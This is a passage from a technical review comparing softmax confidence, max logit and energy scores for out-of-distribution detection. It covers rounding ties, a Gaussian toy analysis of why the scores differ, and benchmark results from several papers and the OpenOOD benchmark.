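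If every input's logits have a mean of zero, M − m equals M, so MSP at a very high temperature ranks inputs as the max logit does. For example, the two sets of centred logits at the end of the previous section, (4, 4, −8) and (3, −1, −2), have MSPs of 0.50 and 0.98 at T = 1, so MSP ranks the second higher. At T = 20 their MSPs are 0.392 and 0.385, so MSP ranks the first higher, as the max logit does at every temperature.

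This special case may be common. Cattelan and Silva found that most of the 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers they studied already had approximately centred logits, while a few had means well away from zero. Their finding concerns ImageNet images, and the mean logit could behave differently on OOD inputs.

### Ties created by rounding

In 32-bit arithmetic, any MSP within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, so inputs that the model classifies very confidently tie for the highest score. Their max logits and energy scores may still differ considerably.

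The usual way of computing the softmax can create ties slightly sooner. Let s be the sum of exp(f_j − M) over the classes below the top one, so that P = 1/(1 + s). If s is less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸, adding it to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1. Such a small s barely changes the value of P, so Blanchard and colleagues consider this addition safe when computing the softmax. But the MSP ranking separates very confident inputs only by their values of s, so inputs whose s is lost in the addition become tied.

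The remedy is to rank inputs by log P = −R and compute R directly from s. Many programming languages have a log1p function, which computes log(1 + s) accurately without first rounding 1 + s. Suppose one input has a single rival 20 units behind and another has a single rival 25 units behind. In 32-bit arithmetic, P rounds to 1 for both, but their remainders, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 × 10⁻¹¹, remain distinct. Computed this way, log P preserves the order of the inputs until the gap is about 87, compared with about 17 for P.

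Subtracting a stored energy score from a stored max logit doesn't work as well. Near 20, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart. If M is 20 and R is less than about 1 × 10⁻⁶, L also rounds to exactly 20, so M − L is zero and the difference needed to compute MSP is lost.

Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect of these ties on misclassification detection, which means telling a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. They compared a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet with smaller convolutional networks (CNNs).

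| Classifier and test data | Share of MSPs rounded to 1 in 32-bit | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| ViT, house numbers | 47.2% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| CNN, house numbers | 17.3% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 93.7% |

The loss was as much as 9 percentage points for the transformer and negligible for the convolutional networks. A tie lowers AUROC only if it gives a right answer the same score as a wrong one that exact arithmetic would have ranked below it. Ties between right answers therefore don't lower AUROC, however many there are.

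Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers, or dividing them by a temperature, before applying the softmax. More precision recovers the original MSP ranking, although 1.9% of the transformer's MSPs on CIFAR-10 still rounded to 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Dividing by a temperature can change the ranking.

Ties can distort FPR95 even more when OOD is the positive class. Suppose 6% of OOD inputs have a P of exactly 1. Any threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs must then reject some with P = 1, which means rejecting every input. FPR95 is therefore 100%, however well P separates the rest.

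The way software orders tied inputs can also change a result. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that rank documents by relevance to a query. One model computed its softmax scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Its score on a common measure of ranking quality could vary by 25.6 points out of 100, depending on the order of tied documents. Converting only the logits to 32-bit before the softmax reduced that range to 1.1 points. Before the conversion, the model scored 75.0 with the software's default order, but would have scored 68.4 on average with the tied documents in random order. Yang and colleagues suspect that relevant documents tended to come earlier in the dataset, so the default order favoured them.

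The energy score can overflow if a program exponentiates the logits directly. In fp16, a common 16-bit format, exp(f) is too large to represent once the logit f exceeds about 11. When Blanchard and colleagues applied the formula directly to the logits of their digit classifier, it returned infinity for 475 of 2,500 images, so those images would all tie under the energy score. Subtracting the max logit before exponentiating and adding it back after taking the log prevented the overflow.

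## Does the identity show that softmax confidence is the worse detector?

Liu and colleagues used the identity to argue that the energy score should replace softmax confidence. Their algebra is correct, but the conclusion also depends on how M and R differ between ID and OOD inputs.

### The argument from offsetting

In the sign convention of Liu and colleagues, the identity is log P = E + M, where the free energy E is minus the energy score. They start from the premise that trained classifiers tend to give familiar inputs a higher max logit and a lower free energy. Either quantity could serve as a detector by itself, but log P is their sum, so the higher M and the lower E partly cancel. If familiar inputs have an M that is 2 units higher on average and an E that is 1.5 units lower, their average log P is only 0.5 higher. On this account, MSP is a worse detector than the free energy because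 adding the max logit cancels most of the signal.

Liu and colleagues call MSP "biased" for this reason, and they measure the bias against the probability density of the inputs, p(x). They define this density from the energy score:

log p(x) = L − log Z,

where the constant Z makes the total probability equal to one. Substituting this into the identity gives

log P = M − log p(x) − log Z.

The log density has a minus sign, and M varies from input to input, so log P does not track the density.

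Later papers repeated the argument, sometimes in stronger terms. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* presents the identity as a theoretical proof that energy outperforms softmax confidence. *ETran* (2023), which uses energy to estimate how well a pretrained model will transfer to a new task, repeats the density-based version of the argument.

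### The two-image illustration

Liu and colleagues support the argument with the two images from the previous section, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN. Their softmax confidences are almost identical, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

The max logits of the photograph and the house number are about as far apart as their energy scores, so the example supports both scores equally. MSP also ranks this pair correctly. The gap between their MSPs looks small only because high probabilities are squeezed close to 1. The score −log(1 − P) ranks inputs exactly as P does, but if the photograph's P was 0.9999, which rounds to 1.0, this score would be 9.2 for the photograph and 4.6 for the house number.

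In the histograms in Liu and colleagues' paper, the MSPs of both groups cluster at high values, while the energy scores form smooth curves. This clustering doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95 unless rounding creates ties, and computing log P directly largely avoids them.

Liu and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that networks with the common ReLU activation can give arbitrarily high softmax confidence to OOD inputs. The energy score can fail on the same inputs. Far enough along a straight line from the origin, each logit of such a network changes linearly with distance. If one logit has a larger slope than the rest, its lead grows without limit and P approaches 1. When the logits are centred, their slopes average to zero, so the largest slope is positive and M and L also grow without limit. For L to fall with distance while P approaches 1, every logit, and therefore their mean, must fall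 too.

### Why offsetting averages do not settle the question

The identity holds for every input, whether ID or OOD, so it cannot show by itself that either score is the better detector. If we swapped the ID and OOD labels, the identity would still hold, but each AUROC would become 100% minus its old value. AUROCs of 90% for energy and 80% for MSP would become 10% and 20%, which reverses their ranking. To argue for energy, we also need facts about how the two groups of inputs differ.

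Liu and colleagues do supply such facts, namely that ID inputs tend to have a higher M and a lower E. But these tendencies are compatible with MSP being the better detector. An invented classifier shows how. Suppose M and R follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with these values:

| | ID mean | OOD mean | Standard deviation in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit, M | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Remainder, R | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

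Within each group, the correlation between M and R is −0.5, so inputs with a higher max logit tend to have a smaller remainder. The mean energy score is 10.5 for ID inputs and 9.0 for OOD inputs. The example therefore shows both tendencies that Liu and colleagues describe, and subtracting L from M cancels three-quarters of the gap in mean M between the groups.

For Gaussian scores,

AUROC = Φ(d / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

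where d is the ID mean minus the OOD mean, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The calculation for each score is:

- **Max logit:** d = 2 and s = 2 in each group, so AUROC = Φ(2/√8) = Φ(0.71) = 76%.
- **MSP, using −R:** d = 0.5 and s = 0.5, so AUROC = Φ(0.5/√0.5) = Φ(0.71) = 76%.
- **Energy:** d = 1.5 and s² = 4 + 0.25 + 2 × (−0.5) × 2 × 0.5 = 3.25, so AUROC = Φ(1.5/√6.5) = Φ(0.59) = 72%.

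MSP does better than energy here because subtracting L from the max logit M shrinks the variation within each group as well as the gap between the groups. M and L have a correlation of 0.97 within each group, so most of that variation cancels. Log P has a quarter of M's gap between the groups, but also a quarter of its standard deviation.

In a ten-class network, R lies between 0 and 2.30, so its standard deviation, which is also that of log P, cannot exceed 1.15. M and L therefore cannot vary independently while keeping the same standard deviations. If they did, log P would have a standard deviation of 2.7 and an AUROC of only 55%, and the offsetting would be as harmful as Liu and colleagues suggest.

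The offsetting argument also applies to energy. Since L = M + R, adding the remainder reduces the gap between the groups whenever ID inputs have smaller remainders on average. In the example, the gap falls from 2 in M to 1.5 in L. By the same reasoning, energy would be a biased version of the max logit. MSP works when ID inputs have smaller remainders, so the term energy adds reduces the gap in the same cases where MSP is useful.

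### Whether familiar inputs have smaller or larger remainders

Training is a reason to expect the remainder R to be smaller on familiar inputs. When the classifier is correct, R equals the cross-entropy loss, which training directly reduces.

Training can raise both the energy score and the MSP of ID inputs. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, point out that the loss raises the correct class's logit, which dominates the log-sum-exp (L), and lowers the others. Their network constrains the length of its feature vectors, but the loss has the same form as in an ordinary classifier. Suppose a correct prediction has a softmax probability P of 0.9 and a single rival has 0.1. A small training step that raises the top logit by 0.10 and lowers the rival's by 0.10 raises L by about 0.08 and log P by about 0.02. Higher energy scores on ID inputs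 therefore do not imply that MSP is failing.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller remainders for ID images than for OOD images in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. The ID images came from 100 ImageNet classes, and the OOD images were nature photographs from iNaturalist. ID images generally had a higher top logit and lower remaining logits, and both differences make R smaller.

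Similarity between classes, which led Hendrycks and colleagues to propose the max logit, can instead make R larger for ID inputs. When the softmax splits its probability among several similar classes, an ID image gets a low P and so a large R. For example, an equal split among five classes gives an R of 1.61. An OOD image that resembles only one class can have an R near zero. If enough ID images are ambiguous in this way, R is larger on average for ID inputs, and adding it to the max logit helps energy separate ID from OOD inputs.

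The max logit avoids the problem because it doesn't include R, but adding R can help if the top logit may be lower when several classes share the evidence for an image than when one class has all of it. The energy score can make up for this difference, because two logits of 7.31 give the same energy score as a single logit of 8. The max logit would still score the ambiguous image 0.69 lower.

Changing only the mean remainders in the Gaussian example shows how much depends on this question.

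| Mean R, ID | Mean R, OOD | AUROC, max logit | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 76% | 76% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 76% | 50% | 78% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 76% | 24% | 84% |

In the last row, which has the means of the first row swapped, MSP is worse than chance and energy is the best score. Energy is also slightly better than the max logit in the middle row, where R has the same mean in both groups. Since M and R are negatively correlated, adding R reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 1.8 without changing the gap.

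Any of the three scores can be the best in this model, depending on how far the mean R of OOD inputs exceeds that of ID inputs. Energy is best when the difference is less than about 0.20, the max logit between 0.20 and 0.50, and MSP above 0.50. The weight of 1 that energy gives R is not special either. Among scores of the form M + aR, the best weight a is −4 in the first row, giving an AUROC of 79%, and +4 in the last row, giving 92%.

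Real remainders are not Gaussian, because R can never be negative, whereas a Gaussian with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 is below zero 16% of the time. When most predictions are confident, R clusters near zero, with a tail towards log K. The means and the correlation are also invented, so we can't use the example to predict which score will work better on a real network.

Some evidence fits the class-similarity mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the max logit beat MSP by only 0.14 percentage points of AUROC on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, but by much more on datasets with hundreds of classes. Those datasets also differed in other ways, such as having higher-resolution images, so the comparison does not isolate class similarity. Class similarity cannot be the only influence, because Shijo and colleagues found that the best treatment of the lower logits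 differed between networks that all used the same 1,000 ImageNet classes.

### The argument from magnitude

The softmax loses only a constant added to every logit, so the claim that it discards the size of the logits is too strong if taken literally. Other papers make this claim to justify preferring energy or the max logit. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, uses it to justify energy.

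*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) supports the magnitude argument with experiments. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting those from unknown ones. The paper tracked AUROC during training and found that the max logit did noticeably better than MSP. Even the magnitude of the feature vector, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes the logits, performed remarkably well as a score. These measurements are better evidence against MSP than the identity is, but they do not show that adding R would improve the max logit.

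The paper's explanation of the result, that the softmax cancels the magnitude of the features, is also not quite right. If the final layer has no biases, doubling the feature vector doubles every logit, which normally raises P. But MSP depends on feature length only through the differences between logits, so a short feature vector that points clearly towards one class can get a higher P than a long one that points between two classes.

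The argument also depends on familiar inputs having larger magnitudes. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which unknown inputs had smaller feature magnitudes. But according to *SmoothOperator* (2026), unknown inputs tend to have *longer* feature vectors in large-scale models. The existing PostMax score counteracts this by dividing the max logit by the vector's length. A longer vector does not guarantee a higher max logit, which also depends on the vector's direction. Still, the tendency towards longer vectors removes one reason to expect a lower M on OOD inputs.

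Some training methods can also break the pattern. van den Bergh and colleagues studied methods that train the network to give small feature magnitudes to examples of unknown classes. On ImageNet, when these examples resembled some of the known classes, the features of those classes shrank too. Detection got worse, especially with scores that use magnitude, such as the max logit.

### The appeal to input density

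Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is a good detector because it tracks the probability density of the inputs. The identity doesn't depend on this claim or prove it. They define this density as exp(L)/Z, and the same construction works for any score whose exponential has a finite total. Using exp(M) instead, for example, would make the max logit "aligned" with a density in the same sense. Whether either density resembles the real distribution of inputs is an empirical question.

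Li, who co-wrote the original energy paper, later showed with Burapacheep that energy need not reflect the real density. Their proof uses the fact that adding the same amount to all of an input's logits leaves its class probabilities unchanged. If that amount is log φ(x), the density implied by the energy score changes from p(x) to one proportional to p(x)φ(x). Classification alone therefore cannot determine which density is right.

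To restore the link, Burapacheep and Li train a network whose feature vectors all have length 1. They assume that all classes are equally common and that each class's features follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is concentrated around one direction on a sphere. Under these assumptions, the log-sum-exp of the logits tracks the log density of the features, not of the images themselves.

Results from the networks of Grathwohl and colleagues, called JEM, are awkward for the density argument. Training encouraged the energy score of these networks to track input density, yet MSP was the better detector. Liu and colleagues report the following AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset:

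| OOD dataset | JEM, MSP | JEM, log density | Ordinary classifier, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 89% | 67% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87% | 67% | 87% |
| CelebA (faces) | 79% | 75% | 78% |

JEM's log density is its energy score minus a constant, so the two rank inputs identically. A conference reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper asked why energy did so much better in their experiments than the log density did for JEM. JEM is hard to train and may have estimated the density poorly. But the ordinary classifier wasn't trained to model input density, and its energy score still did better on all three datasets, so a close match to the input density is unlikely to explain its success.

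## Comparisons on the same trained networks

Which score detects OOD inputs best depends on how the max logits and remainders of real networks are distributed, so finding out takes experiments. In the simplest design, researchers run one trained network on ID and OOD test images and compute every score from the same logits. The network's predictions and accuracy stay the same, so any difference in AUROC or FPR95 must come from the choice of score.

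### Energy against softmax confidence

Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP in this way on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Their OOD images came from six datasets: textures, house numbers (SVHN) and four sets of scenes. FPR95 is the percentage of these images that the detector wrongly accepts.

| OOD dataset | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
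| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

The paper's headline result is the 18-point fall in average FPR95. Average AUROC rose by only 1 point, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN. Average AUPR, with ID as the positive class, fell from 97.92% to 97.83%.

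On CIFAR-100, energy reduced the average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60% and raised the average AUROC from 75.53% to 79.56%. AUROC improved on all six OOD datasets, but most of the FPR95 gain came from the cropped LSUN images, where FPR95 fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. On the other five datasets the average fall was 1.9 points, and FPR95 on SVHN rose slightly. Energy's gains were most consistent on a third network, trained on SVHN, where both measures improved on every OOD dataset. Average FPR95 fell from 22.52% to 13.83%, and average AUROC rose from 96.33% to 97.18%.

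Zhang and colleagues later excluded the resized LSUN images from their benchmark because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect. The CIFAR-10 comparison changes little without them. On average, FPR95 still falls by 16.7 points and AUROC rises by 0.6.

Liu and colleagues reached a much lower FPR95 of 3.32% on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning with outlier images, but this changes the network as well as the score. Their tables show that M + R can beat −R, but they don't include the max logit, so it is unclear whether the max logit alone would have done as well.

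### Max logit against softmax confidence

Hendrycks and colleagues compared max logit with MSP. On CIFAR-10 the average AUROCs were almost equal, at 90.22% for max logit and 90.08% for MSP. The difference was larger for two ResNet-50 networks with more classes. On ImageNet, max logit scored 87.2% and MSP 85.2%. On Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 categories, max logit scored 85.8% and MSP 76.0%.

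These averages include synthetic images, which can have a large effect. For the Places365 network, the results by dataset were:

| OOD dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, max logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 96% |
| Rademacher noise (random pixels of −1 or 1) | 89% | 93% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 72% | 98% |
| Textures | 65% | 79% |
| Places69 | 61% | 64% |

The blobs alone account for about half of the 10-point average gain. Places69 is probably the most realistic test, since it contains scenes from categories that Places365 lacks. AUROC rose by 3 points there, while FPR95 went from 88% to 89%.

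Max logit also helped on real images. For the ImageNet network, it raised the AUROC from 80% to 87% on Textures, from 75% to 77% on LSUN and from 79% to 83% on Places365.

### All the scores on one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared energy, max logit and MSP in OpenOOD v1.5. They trained three ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For ImageNet-1K they used one publicly available ResNet-50. They also tested MSP after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature fitted to ID data. If the logits are centred, raising the temperature moves the MSP ranking towards the max-logit ranking.

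The table gives AUROC in percent, with standard deviations over the three networks where available.

| ID dataset and OOD group | MSP | Temperature-scaled MSP | Max logit | Energy | Energy minus MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 88.09 ± 0.31 | 87.52 ± 0.47 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | −0.45 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 80.90 ± 0.07 | 81.05 ± 0.07 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | +0.64 |
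| ImageNet-200, near | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 83.69 ± 0.04 | 82.90 ± 0.04 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | −0.84 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.02 | 77.14 | 76.46 | 75.89 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 90.97 ± 0.52 | 91.10 ± 0.89 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | +0.48 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 78.74 ± 0.51 | 79.67 ± 0.57 | 79.77 ± 0.61 | +2.01 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.13 ± 0.09 | 90.82 ± 0.09 | 91.11 ± 0.19 | 90.86 ± 0.21 | +0.73 |
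| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.23 | 87.56 | 89.57 | 89.47 | +4.24 |

Energy did better than MSP on all four far-OOD groups but on only one of the four near-OOD groups. On average, energy was 1.9 points better on far-OOD and 0.2 points worse on near-OOD.

Energy and max logit never differed by more than 0.6 points, and max logit was ahead in five of the eight rows. Energy's largest advantage over MSP was on ImageNet-1K far-OOD, but max logit's advantage there was slightly larger, at 4.34 points. The remainder that energy adds to the max logit therefore contributed nothing to the gain there.

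Temperature scaling moves MSP part of the way towards max logit. Temperature-scaled MSP had the highest AUROC on three of the four near-OOD groups, including ImageNet-1K. On every far-OOD group, its AUROC was higher than ordinary MSP's but lower than max logit's.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park et al., 2026) breaks the benchmark's results down by dataset. Energy's average far-OOD gain on ImageNet-200 came entirely from Textures, where AUROC rose from 88.36% to 90.79%. AUROC fell from 92.80% to 92.55% on iNaturalist and was practically unchanged on OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs.

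*CORE* (2026) also tests MSP and energy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Its MSP results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues (68.0% on handwritten digits, for example, instead of 76.1%), so it does not simply repeat their figures, but the pattern is similar. Energy raised AUROC by about half a point on the two near-OOD datasets. On the far-OOD datasets, the change ranged from −0.1 points on Places365 to +5.1 on handwritten digits.

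### Whether the softmax's lost constant explains the gains

The mean logit, which the softmax discards, is very unlikely to account for energy's advantage over MSP in the ResNet-18 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. They used gradient descent with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9. By the formula of Kunin and colleagues, the average final-layer weight vector then shrinks exponentially, ten times faster than it would without momentum.

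For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 100 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128 take about 39,000 steps. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve, averaging about 0.05. The exponent is therefore

39,000 × 0.05 × 0.0005 × 10 ≈ 9.8,

and exp(−9.8) is about 0.00006. The average weight vector ends up at less than a ten-thousandth of its initial length, which makes the mean logit nearly the same for every input, whether ID or OOD. The shrinkage is even greater on ImageNet-200, which has more training images.

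In these networks, the full set of softmax probabilities therefore contains nearly all the information that energy and max logit use to rank inputs. Energy scores 2 points higher than MSP on CIFAR-100 far-OOD and 0.8 points lower on ImageNet-200 near-OOD, and both differences come from using all the probabilities instead of only the largest.

### Larger differences from processing the features

Other methods that leave the trained weights unchanged can affect detection more than the choice among these scores does. ASH, for example, removes many of the values in a late layer and adjusts the rest before computing the energy score. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised AUROC from 89.47% to 95.74% on ImageNet-1K far-OOD but lowered it from 87.58% to 75.27% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD. A detector based on distances to the nearest training examples in feature space reached 90.64% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD,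 higher than every score computed from the logits alone, but only 71.10% on ImageNet-1K near-OOD.

Park and colleagues also tested how much the scores depend on the length of the feature vector. They normalised the trained networks' feature vectors fully, partially or not at all. Full normalisation gives every input's vector the same length.

On ImageNet-200, full normalisation cut energy's AUROC from 87.51% to 64.92% but barely changed MSP's, which went from 87.41% to 87.65%. On CIFAR-10, it raised MSP's AUROC from 89.83% to 92.01%. It also raised the AUROC of ReAct, which caps large feature values before computing the energy score, from 89.31% to 92.10%. Feature length therefore did not reliably indicate familiarity across both datasets.

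Park and colleagues attribute energy's sharp drop in performance on ImageNet-200 to the loss of useful information about magnitude. Smaller logits may be a second cause. If full normalisation sets every length to 1, it probably also makes the logits much smaller, which affects energy in the same way as a high temperature. Energy then loses most of the information in the max logit, while MSP still ranks inputs by roughly M − m. Testing the max logit would help separate the two causes, because shrinking all logits by the same factor does not change how it ranks inputs.

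### Why FPR95 can move far more than AUROC

AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while FPR95 depends on a single threshold. With ID as the positive class, the exact relation is

AUROC = 100% − average FPR,

where the average covers every ID acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. To see why, set the threshold at the score of one ID image. The OOD images that the detector accepts are then the ones that outrank this image. Averaging their share over all ID images gives the probability that a random OOD image outranks a random ID image, which is 100% minus the AUROC (ignoring ties).

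In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, energy cut FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, but the FPR averaged over all acceptance rates, which equals 1 − AUROC, fell only from 9.10% to 8.12%. An 18-point improvement across about 5% of the acceptance rates would be enough to produce that drop in the average.

On Textures, switching from MSP to energy lowered FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but raised the average FPR from 11.50% to 14.78%. Energy therefore accepted fewer textures than MSP at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, but must have accepted more at some other thresholds.

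FPR95 restricts the possible AUROC only loosely. The false positive rate cannot fall as the detector accepts more ID images. If FPR95 is F, written as a fraction, the FPR is therefore at most F below the 95% acceptance rate, and between F and 1 above it. So

0.05F ≤ average FPR ≤ 0.95F + 0.05.

An FPR95 of 33% is compatible with any AUROC from about 64% to 98%, but an FPR95 of 4% requires an AUROC of at least 91%, whichever class counts as positive. For Rademacher noise on ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues list an FPR95 of 4% for max logit alongside an AUROC of 79%. These can't both be right, so one is presumably a misprint. The gains on photographs do not depend on either figure.

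### Opposite FPR95 results on CIFAR-10

The results that Park and colleagues take from OpenOOD v1.5 seem to contradict the large FPR95 gain in Liu and colleagues' study. These results are averaged over all OOD datasets, near and far.

| ID dataset | MSP | Temperature-scaled MSP | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.21% | 39.31% | 48.23% | 48.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.40% | 56.79% | 56.31% | 56.26% |
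| ImageNet-200 | 43.19% | 42.33% | 44.32% | 45.01% |
| ImageNet-1K | 57.14% | 53.79% | 50.06% | 50.46% |

On CIFAR-10, energy's FPR95 is 11 points worse than MSP's, although its AUROC is slightly better, at 90.00% against 89.83%. Averaged over the four ID datasets, energy's AUROC is 1.1 points better than MSP's but its FPR95 is 1.3 points worse, so the overall ranking of the two scores depends on the measure.

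The explanation lies partly in the definition, because Zhang and colleagues' FPR95 counts rejected ID images instead of accepted OOD images.

The two studies share three OOD datasets, so their results can be compared more closely. Each entry below is energy minus MSP, in percentage points, for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A negative difference in error rate favours energy.

| OOD dataset | AUROC, Liu and colleagues | AUROC, Zhang and colleagues | OOD images accepted, Liu and colleagues | ID images rejected, Zhang and colleagues |
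|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | −3.3 | −0.4 | −6.5 | +16.9 |
| SVHN | −0.9 | +0.3 | −12.9 | +9.3 |
| Places365 | +1.7 | +0.3 | −19.3 | +12.4 |

Energy improved FPR95 on all three datasets in Liu and colleagues' comparison and made it worse on all three in Zhang and colleagues', but the two papers define FPR95 differently. Liu and colleagues' version depends on where the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images fall, while Zhang and colleagues' depends on where the highest-scoring 5% of OOD images fall. The networks also differed, so the table doesn't prove that a single network would show both effects.

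But the AUPR results suggest that something similar happened within Liu and colleagues' network. A strict threshold accepts few ID images, so even a few high-scoring OOD images noticeably lower precision. AUPR is therefore more sensitive than AUROC to OOD images near the top of the ranking. On Textures, energy had a better FPR95 than MSP but a lower AUPR (95.41% against 97.16%).

The remainder R may be the reason. Ambiguous ID images have a large R, so MSP ranks them near the bottom, and energy ranks them higher. This would reduce the number of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. At the top of the ranking, energy can place an OOD image with an unusually high max logit above many ID images, even when the network classifies those ID images with near certainty. Neither study reports the distributions of M and R needed to test this explanation.

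Which error rate matters depends on how the detector will be used. Liu and colleagues' threshold rejects just 5% of familiar inputs, but catching 95% of near-OOD images on CIFAR-10 means rejecting far more. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) reports that the share of familiar images rejected at that detection rate (FPR95) is 48.17% for MSP and 61.34% for energy. MSP is clearly better here, but a detector that rejects about half of all familiar images would suit few applications.

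### What three training runs can and cannot show

Training the same architecture again with a different random seed produces a somewhat different network. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over ten random batches of test images, which reduces the noise from the choice of images but not the variation between trained networks. Zhang and colleagues addressed that variation with three training runs.

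The published standard deviations describe each score separately, but comparing two scores requires the standard deviation of their difference, which cannot exceed the sum of the separate ones. For energy and MSP on ImageNet-200 near-OOD, it is therefore at most 0.11 points. MSP leads by 0.84 points there, so the difference is unlikely to be due to the random seed. On CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.71 for near-OOD and 1.35 for far-OOD, while the differences are only 0.45 and 0.48, so the published figures don't establish which score is better. Both scores come from the same networks, so their AUROCs may well rise and fall together, which would make the difference vary less than these limits allow. Subtracting the AUROCs within each run before computing the standard deviation would show how much it varies.

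FPR95 can vary much more between runs than AUROC. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* gives FPR95 standard deviations of 3.92 points for MSP and 4.63 for energy on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, compared with 0.25 and 0.46 for AUROC. The variation also depends on the dataset. *AOE* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.33 for MSP's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 near-OOD.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to about six times it.

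Later papers do not necessarily add independent evidence. Park and colleagues take their baseline figures from the OpenOOD results, and the MSP figures in *AOE* and *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* are identical where they overlap. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses the benchmark's three official ResNet-18 networks for each of the smaller datasets and a fixed network for ImageNet-1K. Agreement between such papers confirms the calculation but doesn't show that newly trained networks would behave the same way.

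More random seeds would not show how a different architecture or training method affects the comparison. The largest AUROC difference in OpenOOD v1.5, energy's 4.24-point lead over MSP on ImageNet-1K far-OOD, comes from a single ResNet-50. On ImageNet-200, with the same OOD datasets, the lead was 0.73 points. The lead may be larger on ImageNet-1K because it has more classes, as the class-similarity argument predicts, but the ImageNet-200 networks were ResNet-18s, so the architecture or training could also explain the difference.

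## Comparisons across architectures and training recipes

OpenOOD v1.5 measured the gap between energy and MSP on ImageNet-1K with a single ResNet-50. Tests on other networks show that the best of the three scores depends on the network, and sometimes on the measure. These differences may be due partly to the architecture and partly to the training recipe, meaning the loss, data augmentation, schedule and any pretraining.

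### Six networks with the same classes

Shijo and colleagues computed the three scores on six pretrained ImageNet networks. ResNet-50d, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2 are convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT, Swin and Eva are transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another. The figures below are averages over six OOD datasets: iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O.

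| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, max logit | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, max logit | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.70 | 74.76 | 73.90 | 77.82 | 80.26 | 86.06 |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.64 | 83.17 | 83.61 | 74.95 | 66.39 | 64.33 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.87 | 79.06 | 75.96 | 56.76 | 55.93 | 63.70 |
| ViT | 85.85 | 83.21 | 81.38 | 45.21 | 39.92 | 40.86 |
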